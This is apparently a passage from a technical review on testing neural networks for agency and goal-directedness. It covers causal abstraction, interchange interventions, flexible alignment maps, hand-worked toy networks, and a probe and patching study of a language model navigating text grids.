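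Geiger and colleagues work through a similar problem, in which a network sees two pairs of shapes and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 possible inputs. This gives 6,561 possible swaps for each intermediate variable and 531,441 for both at once. They chose the network's weights by hand to fit the high-level model, and the network passes every test. For larger networks, researchers can try only a sample of the possible swaps.

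Interchange interventions also swap in only activity that some input produces. None of the four pictures shows a floor where commands have no effect, so no swap can set E to zero. A perfect score would therefore not show whether the network stops responding to the cheese on such a floor, which the test for terminal edges requires.

### Steps in one run and policies across worlds

The model with E, V and C describes what happens within a single run. The experimenter can see how the network reaches its decision by copying the signal for a blue floor into a run on a white floor. The network then steers away from the cheese, and the mouse usually misses it because the floor is still white.

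The causal definition of agency uses mechanised models, which describe how a policy differs between worlds. Geiger and colleagues also allow interventions that rewrite a variable's equation, but in their models every other equation stays the same. In a mechanised model, the policy may change in response to such an intervention.

To apply the causal test to the circuit, a researcher also has to specify how the environment determines the network's inputs. If every reversed floor is blue, the high-level model implies that the policy responds to how the floor works. If someone painted the floors at random, the circuit and its accuracy score would stay the same, but the policy would no longer respond to how the floor works.

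*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) defines a form of abstraction between two mechanised models that maps mechanism variables as well as object-level ones. This abstraction could connect a detailed description of an adaptive system to a simple one. But a researcher would first need a mechanised model of the network and its surroundings, which an analysis of the circuit alone does not provide.

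### Maps that can fit almost anything

The definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the conversion into new coordinates may be. Most studies use only linear maps, such as rotations, on the assumption that networks store concepts along straight directions in their activity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine what happens without this limit. They prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network under five assumptions:

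1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The result covers interventions that use values that other inputs or swaps can produce. If every layer keeps all inputs distinct, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activity and calculate any variable in any algorithm. If every layer can also lead to every output, the map can convert the altered variables back into activity that produces the algorithm's output. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the circuit.

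Sutter and colleagues show that researchers can find such maps in practice. In their task, a language model reads about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. With a flexible non-linear map, a simple algorithm for the task reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights. A larger model, with 410 million parameters, began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible non-linear map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely.

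The researchers themselves reply that their proof shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The learned map scored poorly when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. Testing with new names is a useful check, but the high scores on random networks also came from held-out examples, so testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough.

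Another reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this as a question of which operations on a network should count as evidence. It reports that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found a case in small recurrent networks. This supports trying linear maps first, but the lack of known cases may partly reflect how rarely researchers look for non-linear storage.

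Linear maps can also create false pathways. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that some of them connect causally unrelated features, which then behave like the variable in the explanation. More flexible maps increase this risk. In one such pathway, the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A false pathway doesn't prove that the real feature is absent, since the network may store it in another form.

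Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to an earlier debate about probes, which may learn the answer themselves if they are powerful enough. Researchers never agreed on how to trade off a probe's complexity against its accuracy, and they now have no agreed way to do so for alignment maps either.

With a flexible enough map, a network that only stores the right command for each picture could pass as one that estimates effects and values. A behavioural criterion of agency depends only on outputs, so in a check against one, this problem mainly affects what one can say about the network's steps.

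### Several explanations for the same network

Restricting the map can still leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check many candidate explanations one by one. Their main example computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The maze network's task is the same with the labels reversed, because its command depends on whether E and V have the same sign.

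The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits that still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, in every way consistent with their activity. This gave an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Working in the other direction, they took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

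Some of these counts are more worrying than others. The 45,543 labelled circuits had to reproduce the output and fit the recorded activity, but they did not have to pass any interchange interventions. The 159 alignments passed a stricter test but cover only two algorithms, so most differ in where they place the steps. Still, both algorithms passed perfectly, so even a perfect interchange score does not show which one the network uses.

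Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. However, training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This gives some reason to hope that networks with many tasks have fewer competing explanations, though nobody has shown this for large language models.

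One reply that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. Another is to demand more of an explanation, such as requiring researchers to account for every internal state and justify whatever they leave out. In the team's own experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation, and the team doubts that one extra neuron justifies rejecting an entirely different account. They acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

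The definition does not require the alignment to be unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignments can connect the same two causal models. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement under interventions does not by itself determine where the network represents each high-level variable.

The pragmatic reply works well for deriving a verdict, because explanations that correctly predict the behaviour in every planned test lead to the same verdict. They can still make different predictions about untested situations. On a grey floor where commands make no difference, the model with E, V and C would predict no response to the cheese if E were zero there. A rival that treats every floor except a blue one as ordinary would predict that the network still steers towards the cheese. Running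 the network on grey floors would rule out at least one of them.

### Evidence to collect before deriving a verdict

- **A fixed hypothesis:** the high-level model and the permitted kinds of map, which the researcher writes down before the search.
- **Varied swaps:** accuracy for each internal variable, using sources that differ from the base in several ways, with a separate figure for swaps that should change the output.
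- **A new kind of input:** accuracy on inputs that differ systematically from those used to find the map, such as mazes in an unfamiliar drawing style.
- **An untrained control:** the same search on a network with random weights, where a high score would show that the map is too flexible.
- **A rival:** at least one other explanation that fits the same data, and the result of a test on which the two disagree.

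### Detecting goal-directedness with a classifier

A classifier that recognised goal-directed networks from their internal activity would save most of this work. Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to build one in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They start from three ways to generate a policy. The first is to pick a policy at random. The second is to pick a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. In the third, only some situations carry a reward, so a good policy has to look further ahead.

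They compare two of these methods and define a policy's goal-directedness as its probability under the more goal-directed method divided by its probability under the other. If the two methods are equally common and a classifier assigns probability c to the more goal-directed one, this ratio is c/(1 − c), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

In 10,000 small artificial environments, nearly optimal policies stayed in the same state less often than other policies, and this was the best clue for telling them apart. But this describes a policy's behaviour in its environment, so the result does not show that goal-directedness can be detected inside a network.

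Xu and Rivera trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B further on maths problems. Some copies received feedback on one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others on every token. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their internal activity and tested it on copies trained on different maths problems. The classifier rated the one-token copies as most likely to have had sparse feedback, then copies with feedback on ten tokens, then copies with feedback on every token.

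The classifier detected a difference between training methods, but the connection to goals is weak. The experiment did not test whether the one-token copies planned further ahead or pursued anything more persistently. Those copies also received less feedback per text, so the classifier may have detected how much the extra training had changed the model. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary and acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems are goal-directed. Like any probe, their classifier does not show whether the activity it detects affects behaviour.

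Rajcic and Søgaard tried something similar with weights instead of activity. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks of sorting points into two groups. They then used linear and non-linear classifiers to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. When there were enough networks to draw a conclusion, the classifiers did no better than chance.

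Rajcic and Søgaard attribute the classifiers' failure to multiple realisability, the possibility that very different internal arrangements serve the same goal. If two networks can pursue cheese through unrelated circuits, a classifier may find nothing that the circuits share. This is a serious problem for a universal goal detector, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it may appear. A network's weights determine its behaviour, so if the two tasks call for different answers, the weights contain the information needed to tell the networks apart. One could recover it by running each network on a few inputs. These classifiers failed to extract that information, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of classifier may be responsible.

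Neurons have no fixed order, which is likely an obstacle. A hidden layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the network does the same thing in each case as long as the neurons keep their connections. A classifier that reads the weights as a plain list may treat each ordering as something new. The copies of Llama-2-7B all came from the same original model, so their neurons probably kept similar roles. This may help explain why that classifier worked on new copies.

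The networks in the experiment also sorted points rather than taking actions with consequences, so a "goal" here was just the task a network had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard did not intervene on the networks. An interchange intervention tests what particular neurons do in one network, and it can succeed even if no other network does the task that way. Multiple realisability still means that researchers have to find the circuit again in each new network. They may also have to find more than one in the same network, since Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a single system could contain several algorithms for the same goal.

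### Goals that depend on the surroundings

Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside a system on the grounds that its surroundings partly determine what its goals are. In one of their examples, a mouse might learn to find cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. In another, an astronaut who sets out for the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, even if she doesn't know they are the same. They also cite research on mice whose brain activity tracked progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without representing the goal itself.

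This is a good argument against reading a goal from the name of a circuit. Researchers might find a part that detects yellow and be unable to tell from the network's internals whether to call its goal "cheese" or "yellow things". But they can judge agency without finding an internal symbol for cheese, by combining the explanation with facts about each test situation. If the explanation is that a circuit steers the mouse towards yellow, it predicts that in a maze where only the cheese is yellow, the mouse will follow the cheese wherever the experimenter puts it, so the two goals fit equally well. If the experimenter adds a yellow sponge and dyes the cheese blue, the same explanation predicts that the mouse will go to the sponge.

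## Deriving the test result from the circuit: a worked example

The mouse-on-ice example is simple enough that the whole check can be done by hand. It uses three small, made-up networks that each choose left or right for the mouse. Each network receives two accurate numbers as input: p, the chance that the mouse lands on the side the network chooses, and q, the chance that the cheese is on the right. All figures for the networks follow from their definitions by arithmetic.

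- The product network computes a = 2p − 1 and b = 2q − 1 and multiplies them to get c = ab. It chooses right if c is above zero and left otherwise.
- The q-only network computes b = 2q − 1 and chooses right if b is above zero and left otherwise. It receives p too, but no later part of the network uses it.
- The table network has nine case units, one for each combination of p = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 with q = 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Each input switches on one unit, which leads to a stored answer. The answer is the best choice, or left if both choices are equally good.

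In the product network, c is the advantage of going right used in the causal test. This network therefore calculates the quantity that determines the best choice, while the table network only stores the results.

| p | q | Product network | q-only network | Table network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | right | right | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | left | left | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | left | right | left |
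| 0.25 | 0.1 | right | left | right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | left | right | left |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | left | left | left |

All three choose left when q = 0.5. They also act alike whenever p = 0.75, because a is then positive and c has the same sign as b. An experimenter who moved the cheese but never changed the ice would therefore find no difference in any number of trials. On ice with p = 0.25, the q-only network gets the cheese 30 per cent of the time and the other two get it 70 per cent.

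### Applying the causal test

The system is a frozen network that can detect every change in its input. The causal model contains the network's choice D, the landing position X and the utility U. The experimenter controls the ice through p and the cheese through q. The network's policy is the choice it makes while p and q stay the same from trial to trial.

The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the policy is terminal if the policy responds to q on ordinary ice but stops responding when the choice makes no difference. With p = 0.75, changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 switches all three networks from right to left. With p = 0.5, the same change has no effect on the product network or the table network, which choose left both times. The q-only network still switches, so its arrow is not terminal. No other arrow leads to its policy, because the policy does not depend on p. The algorithms therefore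 find no decision, goal or agent in this network.

The other two networks also respond to p, except when q = 0.5, where they choose left whatever the value of p. The arrow representing this response is not terminal, so the algorithms label D as a decision, U as its goal and X as chance. Such an arrow can still matter in practice. Kenton and colleagues find the same kind in a system whose commands a human can override, because a policy that did not depend on the chance of an override would generally do worse.

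The table network passes partly because of how it handles ties. Suppose someone changed its answer for p = 0.5 and q = 0.9 from left to right. Both answers are equally good there, so the network would still make a best choice in all nine cases. But it would now respond to q when its choice made no difference, so it would fail the test. Knowing that a network stores a best answer for every case is therefore not enough to predict whether it will pass. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorem by assuming that an agent always settles ties in the same order.

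The verdict also depends on which changes the network can detect. The input p can describe ice on which the mouse lands on the side the network chose, on the opposite side, or some mixture of the two, but not ice that always carries the mouse to the right. The theorem assumes that the experimenter can also make that change, so it does not strictly apply to these networks, although the algorithms still give a clear answer for the changes available.

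### Calculating the agent-device posterior

For the posterior, let the observer consider two goals, reaching the cheese and avoiding it, with equal weight. Every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the device description has a separate context for each pair of p and q. With two possible choices, of which K out of T are best for a goal, the formula from Orseau and colleagues reduces to

P(choices | goal) = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, K)].

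The best choice for reaching the cheese is the worst for avoiding it, so a value of K for one goal becomes T − K for the other. Since C(T, K) = C(T, T − K), both goals give the same probability, and averaging over them leaves it unchanged. A context with n identical choices contributes a factor of 1/(n + 1) to the device probability.

Ten trials at p = 0.75 and q = 0.9 reproduce the earlier result for a mouse that goes right ten times in a row. Both descriptions give a probability of 1/11, so the posterior is 0.50 for all three networks.

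Now keep p at 0.75 but run five trials with q = 0.1 and five with q = 0.9. All ten choices are still best for reaching the cheese, so the agent description again gives 1/11. The device description has two contexts with five identical choices each, which gives 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. For all three networks, the posterior is

(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 36/47 = 0.77.

Finally, run five trials in each of the four settings that combine p = 0.25 or 0.75 with q = 0.1 or 0.9. Every network repeats its choice within a setting, so the device description gives (1/6)⁴ = 1/1,296 in all three cases. The product network and the table network make the best choice in all 20 trials, which gives 1/21 for the agent description. Their posterior is

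(1/21) / (1/21 + 1/1,296) = 1,296/1,317 = 0.984.

The q-only network makes the best choice in the ten trials with p = 0.75 and the worst in the ten with p = 0.25. There are C(20, 10) = 184,756 ways to place ten best choices among 20 trials, so the agent description gives 1/(21 × 184,756) = 1/3,879,876. The posterior is

1,296 / (1,296 + 3,879,876) = 0.0003.

Changing p thus reduces the q-only network's posterior from 0.77 to almost nothing, even though this criterion was not designed around interventions.

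A high posterior probability of agency does not identify the goal, because a system that always fails to avoid the cheese looks the same as one that always reaches it. Limiting the error rate to values below one half distinguishes the two goals. After ten perfect trials, the probability that the goal is "reach the cheese", given that the system is an agent, becomes 2,047/2,048. The probability of agency stays the same, because the limit raises the likelihood of the data under one goal by exactly as much as it lowers it under the other.

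The treatment of ties also affects this criterion. Suppose the experimenter adds ten trials at p = 0.5, five with each value of q. The probability of the observed choices under the device description is now (1/6)⁶ = 1/46,656. If an agent chooses at random whenever both choices are equally good, the probability under the agent description for the product and table networks falls by a factor of 2¹⁰ to 1/21,504, and the posterior drops from 0.984 to 0.68. The trials that the causal test relies on therefore make these networks look less like agents under this criterion, because the networks always choose left where the agent model assigns even odds.

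The formula from Orseau and colleagues gives an even lower posterior of 0.42, because it allows for mistakes even in these trials, where no choice could be a mistake. If the observer instead assumes that the agent settles all ties the same way, with left and right equally likely beforehand, the posterior is 0.999. The observer has to choose one of these rules before running the trials.

### Predicting the verdicts

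The calculations so far used the networks' choices. To check an explanation, a researcher has to predict the same verdicts from the circuit before looking at those choices:

1. Write the choice as a function of everything the experimenter will vary, using only the circuit.
2. For the causal test, set p to 0.5 in that function and see whether q still matters. Do the same at a value of p where the choice makes a difference. Then set q to 0.5 and see whether p matters.
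3. For the posterior, work out the choice in each planned trial. Count the best choices for each goal and the identical choices in each context, then put the counts into the formulas.
4. Predict how the choice will change when an experimenter replaces particular internal values.
5. Patch those values, then run the network on the planned tests and compare.

In the product network, a = 0 when p = 0.5, so c = 0 for every q. When p = 0.75, c has the same sign as b, so q has an effect. When q = 0.5, b = 0, so p has no effect. The network therefore passes the causal test, and this argument covers every value of p and q. Since c is positive exactly when right is the better choice, K must be 20 in the four-setting experiment, which gives a posterior of 0.984.

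The function for the q-only network does not contain p. If q matters on ordinary ice, it must matter just as much at p = 0.5, so the network fails the causal test. Its choice is best when a is positive and worst when a is negative, so K = 10 and the posterior is 0.0003.

The table network has no such formula, so the researcher has to read its stored answers. The answers for p = 0.75 include both left and right, so q matters. All three answers for p = 0.5 are left, as are all three for q = 0.5. The causal verdict is therefore the same as for the product network. In the four settings used for the posterior, the stored answers are all best for reaching the cheese, so K is again 20.

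### Patching the internal value of q

To confirm these predictions, the experimenter first runs a network with q = 0.1 and records b = −0.8. In a second run with q = 0.9 and the same p, the experimenter replaces b = 0.8 with the recorded value. The table network has no part that holds q by itself. There, the experimenter switches off the active case unit and switches on the one for the same p and q = 0.1. The table shows the choice before and after the patch:

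| p | Product network | q-only network | Table network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | right → left | right → left | right → left |
| 0.5 | left → left | right → left | left → left |
| 0.25 | left → right | right → left | left → right |

All nine results agree with the predictions. The experimenter has to patch q at several values of p because someone who mistook the q-only network for the product network would predict the top row correctly and discover the mistake only in the other two rows.

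The reverse experiment tests whether q affects the output by any route other than b. The experimenter changes the input from q = 0.9 to q = 0.1 but holds b at 0.8. The product network and the q-only network keep their original choices, so the whole effect of q passes through b. Geiger and colleagues show that causal abstraction includes, as a special case, this kind of analysis, which separates the effect that passes through an internal variable from the effect that bypasses it.

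In the product network, the experimenter can also patch a. Copying a = 0 from a run with p = 0.5 into a run with p = 0.75 makes the network choose left for every q, even though its choice matters on this ice. This directly tests the part of the circuit that switches off the response to the cheese. The same experiment was impossible in the maze network with white and blue floors because none of its pictures produced a value of zero.

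### When the explanation is incomplete

The explanations of these three networks are complete, but explanations of trained networks rarely are. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied what one can prove about a network's behaviour from a partial understanding of its circuits. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. By examining the weights, they found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to.

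Running a network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof based on how the network divides into three pathways took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent. A proof that used more of the explanation took about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2 per cent. The guarantees are lower because these proofs use worst-case bounds for whatever the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues also found that small unexplained errors in successive parts of the network can add up in the worst case and make the guarantee worthless, even when the actual error is small.

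The table network resembles the exhaustive proof because deriving its test result requires looking up individual cases. If the table stored an answer for every combination of 100 values of p and 100 values of q, it would have 10,000 entries, and showing that q has no effect at p = 0.5 would require reading 100 of them. The derivation for the product network would be as short as before.

We can also make the worst-case assumption for the product network. Suppose an explanation predicts c only to within 0.05. In the four settings used for the posterior, c is 0.4 or −0.4, so its sign is certain and the posterior of 0.984 still follows. But at p = 0.5, the true value of c could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.05. The researcher could not tell whether the network's choice responds to q there, so the causal verdict would not follow from the explanation.

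A small error in a can change the causal verdict. If the network computed a as 2p − 0.98, then c at p = 0.5 would be 0.016 for q = 0.9 and −0.016 for q = 0.1, so the network would switch from right to left and fail the test. Yet it would choose wrongly only for p between 0.49 and 0.5, where the mistake lowers the chance of getting the cheese by less than 2 percentage points. It seems unreasonable to call the original network an agent but not this one. A researcher could avoid this by deciding in advance that the response to q may vanish at 0.5 or at some p close to it.

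### Three strengths of agreement

An explanation can agree with a criterion of agency in three increasingly demanding ways. In the weakest, the explanation and the network receive the same verdict, which can happen even when the explanation is badly wrong. Suppose a researcher gets a sign wrong and reports that the product network chooses right when c is below zero. This explanation describes a network that avoids cheese, so it predicts the wrong choice in all four settings where p and q differ from 0.5. But the network it describes would still respond to q on ordinary ice and stop responding at p = 0.5, so it would pass the causal test. Its posterior would also be 0.984, because the two goals are interchangeable in the formula. The check therefore compares behaviour as well as verdicts.

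Agreement is stronger when the researcher can derive the verdict from the circuit. The researcher works out the correct choice in every planned test without running the network, and the verdict follows from those choices. This is possible for both the product network and the table network, though for the table network it covers only the nine stored cases. Given p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, the product network computes c = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and chooses right, while the table network has no stored answer.

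The two networks behave identically over the nine cases. Geiger and colleagues represent behaviour as a causal model with two variables, an input and an output, and such a model cannot distinguish the two networks. Neither can LIME, a popular method that explains a network by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that LIME's creators present giving the same explanation to networks with the same behaviour as an advantage.

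Agreement is strongest when parts of the definition match parts of the circuit. The causal definition refers to two effects: the effect of the choice on the mouse's position, and the effect of the position on the mouse's utility. It also requires that the response to the second effect disappear when the first is cut. In the product network, a represents the first effect, b represents the second, and multiplying them meets this requirement. An experimenter can patch a and b separately and get the predicted result each time, so the product network reaches this level too.

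The table network does not, at least if the map between the explanation and the network has to be linear. Suppose the network adds up its case units, counting +1 for each active unit that leads to right and −1 for each that leads to left, and chooses right if the total is above zero. A linear swap combines part of the activity from a base run with another part from a source run. The total after the swap is therefore f + g, where f depends only on the base and g only on the source.

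Suppose the swap is supposed to keep p from the base and take q from the source. Hold the base's q and the source's p fixed, so that f varies only with the base's p and g only with the source's q. The total then has to satisfy four conditions:

- f(0.75) + g(0.9) > 0
- f(0.25) + g(0.1) > 0
- f(0.75) + g(0.1) ≤ 0
- f(0.25) + g(0.9) ≤ 0

The first two lines add up to a positive number, but the last two contain the same four terms and add up to zero or a negative number. No linear map can therefore meet all four conditions, and so none can isolate a value of q in the case units that behaves as the product explanation requires.

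A non-linear map can easily do it by arranging the nine case units in a grid, with a row for each p and a column for each q. Replacing q then means moving to another column in the same row, and the table network passes every swap of q that the product network passes. But such a map would work for any nine stored answers, so the swaps test only whether the answers are right, which the behaviour had already shown.

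This is a small example of the problem that Sutter and colleagues describe. They repeated an earlier experiment on networks that compare pairs of shapes. When they allowed more powerful maps, the first layer was no longer clearly the easiest to match to the algorithm. The claim that the table network lacks the parts named in the definition therefore holds only if we limit which maps are allowed.

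The agent-device posterior for the table network is 0.984 in favour of an agent, even though the network's case units correspond exactly to the contexts of the device description. Both assign an answer to each pair of p and q. The posterior favours an agent because the device description has to allow for all 16 ways of assigning left or right to the four settings, while perfect pursuit of the two goals produces only two of them. As with the reactive Go network, the circuit does not affect the score. Whether a stored table can be an agent at all is a philosophical question that these formulas cannot settle.

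Reading the table first could reverse the result by changing the observer's prior. If the observer put all the prior weight for devices on a device with exactly this table, the device description would give the 20 choices a probability of 1, and the posterior would fall to 1/22, or about 0.045.

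## Trained networks examined from outside and inside

Nobody appears to have applied both a formal criterion of agency and a circuit analysis to the same trained network. A search of arXiv in October 2026 found no such study from 2025 or 2026, although it would have missed work published only elsewhere. The closest studies combine behavioural tests with probes or interventions.

### A language model in a grid

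The closest study is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, in which Arghal, Chen and colleagues test GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. At every step, the model receives the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, so it doesn't need to explore or remember anything. It writes some reasoning and then moves up, down, left or right.

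The researchers made ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each grid. They compared every move with the best moves found by a standard path-finding algorithm. On average, 97.3 per cent of moves were among the best on 7 × 7 grids, and 78.7 per cent on 15 × 15 grids.

Comparing moves with the best ones is not a criterion of agency, since it measures success at a goal that the researchers chose. Arghal and colleagues cite the formal measures by MacDermott and colleagues and by Everitt and colleagues, but calculate neither. We can get a rough idea of the MEG score by supposing that each position has one best move and that the other three are equally bad. If a model makes the best move with frequency a, its score per move is

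a log₂(4a) + (1 − a) log₂(4(1 − a)/3).

This gives 1.78 bits on the smallest grids and 0.92 on the largest, out of a possible 2. An accurate calculation would have to account for positions with several best moves and for mistakes of different sizes.

Arghal and colleagues next changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating or transposing each one, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to the model's performance over 300 pairs of grids. The researchers conclude that incidental features of the layout do not drive the model's behaviour.

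The test can miss a directional habit. Suppose the model tends to go right, so it does well when the goal is on the right and badly when it is on the left. Reflection moves the goal to the other side. If the original grids have the goal on each side equally often, the gains and losses from reflection cancel, and the test finds no average difference however strong the habit is. Comparing the model's accuracy for goals in different directions would reveal the habit.

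The experiments with keys are more informative. When the model needed a key to open a door on its way to the goal, it succeeded in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a third set of grids, one of two equally short paths contained a useless key. The model collected this key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent on matching grids without a key.

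Removing the door is close to an experiment for a terminal edge, because it removes the key's effects. A system that pursued the key only as a means should then ignore it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also be responsible, since it included a note, labeled "Important", that the model must pick up the key before it could open the door.

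The researchers do not report how often the model would have crossed the key's square if it had been empty, or how often it took the corresponding path on the grids without a key. To classify the key as a goal under the causal definition, they would also have to show that the attraction disappears when no move can bring the model closer to the key.

### A map and a plan in the model's activity

To find out what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activity at the end of the prompt, just before it starts to reason. Each probe took this activity and a square's coordinates, and predicted whether the square held the model, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid. The predictions for all the squares formed a decoded map.

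A non-linear probe classified up to 75.7 per cent of squares correctly on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The non-linear probe found between 83 and 99 per cent of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it often marked neighbouring squares as goals too. Its top predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two steps off on average. It was less reliable at identifying walls.

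Arghal and colleagues infer from the gap between the probes that the model stores the map non-linearly. The non-linear probe may instead have computed part of the map itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this doubt about Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello without showing it a board. Non-linear probes recovered the board from the network's activity. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network's predictions changed to fit the new position, and later work decoded the board with linear probes. The map in GPT-OSS-20B has no such further evidence to support it, and Arghal and colleagues do not report how well the same probe performs on the activity of an untrained model.

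The probe's accuracy in decoding the map falls from about 75 to 60 per cent once the model has finished reasoning. The researchers suggest that the activity has shifted towards choosing the next move. They support this with a second kind of probe, which predicts the next ten moves at once so it cannot use its first predictions to work out later ones. The best version predicted the first move correctly in 41.5 per cent of cases using activity from before reasoning and 66.5 per cent using activity from after it. Sequences of five or more moves were predicted better from activity before reasoning, with all five moves correct in 7.3 per cent of cases.

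The probes' accuracy should be compared with that of the best guess from the statistics of the routes alone. Arghal and colleagues instead compare it with random guessing, which would predict five moves correctly about 0.1 per cent of the time. Routes through a grid often go straight, so a fixed guess can do much better than that. If the first move were equally likely to be in any direction and each later move repeated the last with probability 0.7, always guessing five moves to the right would succeed in 0.25 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 6 per cent of cases. Larger probes were not consistently more accurate, which is some evidence that the probes were not solving the grids themselves.

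### Do the model's mistakes fit the decoded map?

A move may be a mistake on the true grid but sensible given what the model believes. Arghal and colleagues therefore calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the model did:

| Grid size | Moves that are best on the true grid | Moves that are best on the decoded map | Mistakes that are best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
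| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

They conclude from the last column that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures. This follows only if 57.9 per cent is higher than the rate expected by chance, which neither the main text nor the appendix gives.

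The chance rate could be high. Suppose the goal is above and to the right of the model, but walls make left the only good move. The decoded map often misses walls, and on a map without these walls both up and right are best moves. A model that picked at random among its three possible mistakes would move up or right 67 per cent of the time. The rate would be 33 per cent if the decoded map had a single best move that differed from the true one, and zero if both maps had the same best moves.

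The results for different wall densities fit this concern. The decoded map accounts for 88.4 per cent of mistakes on nearly open grids, where there are often two best moves, but for only 37.4 per cent in full mazes, where there is usually one. Real errors in the model's map could produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could shift the decoded goal equally far in a random direction and count how many mistakes still fit. They could also delete the walls from the true grid. If the grid without walls explains as many mistakes as the decoded map does, the model may simply be heading straight for the goal.

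The average of 57.9 per cent is uncertain. It counts every grid size equally, although the model made about eight times as many mistakes per move on the largest grids as on the smallest. Weighting the grid sizes by their error rates gives about 63 per cent, but weighting the published figures for each density in the same way gives about 51 per cent.

The appendix gives a more useful figure, the share of moves that are wrong on the decoded map but right on the true grid. Together with the table, it implies that on 7 × 7 grids 1.3 per cent of all moves are best only on the decoded map and 8.6 per cent only on the true grid. On 15 × 15 grids the shares are 12.8 and 13.1 per cent. So where the maps disagree about a move, the true grid predicts the model's behaviour much better on small grids and about equally well on large ones. The rough MEG score on the smallest grids is 1.38 bits for the decoded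 map and 1.78 bits for the true grid.

If the model acted on the decoded map, the map should predict its moves better than the true grid does. Arghal and colleagues reply that choosing a single position for the goal throws away the model's uncertainty. They show that more moves count as best when they allow 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the model and the goal. Their explanation is reasonable, but some increase is inevitable, because with enough candidate goals in different directions almost any move is best for one of them. A fair comparison would use the same number of random positions near the true ones.

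### What patching changed

The researchers also tested whether the representations affect behaviour. They took pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the model or the goal, and kept only pairs where the two grids had no best move in common and the model moved correctly on both. They then copied activity from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other.

Patching one layer at a time did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs, which covered three layers and four places in the text: all the grid symbols, only the altered ones, the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning. The move changed only when the activity in all layers was replaced at once. According to the main text, this worked only at the grid symbols or just before the answer, but according to the appendix, it always worked. The move stayed the same in all 144 runs of a control where it should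 not have changed.

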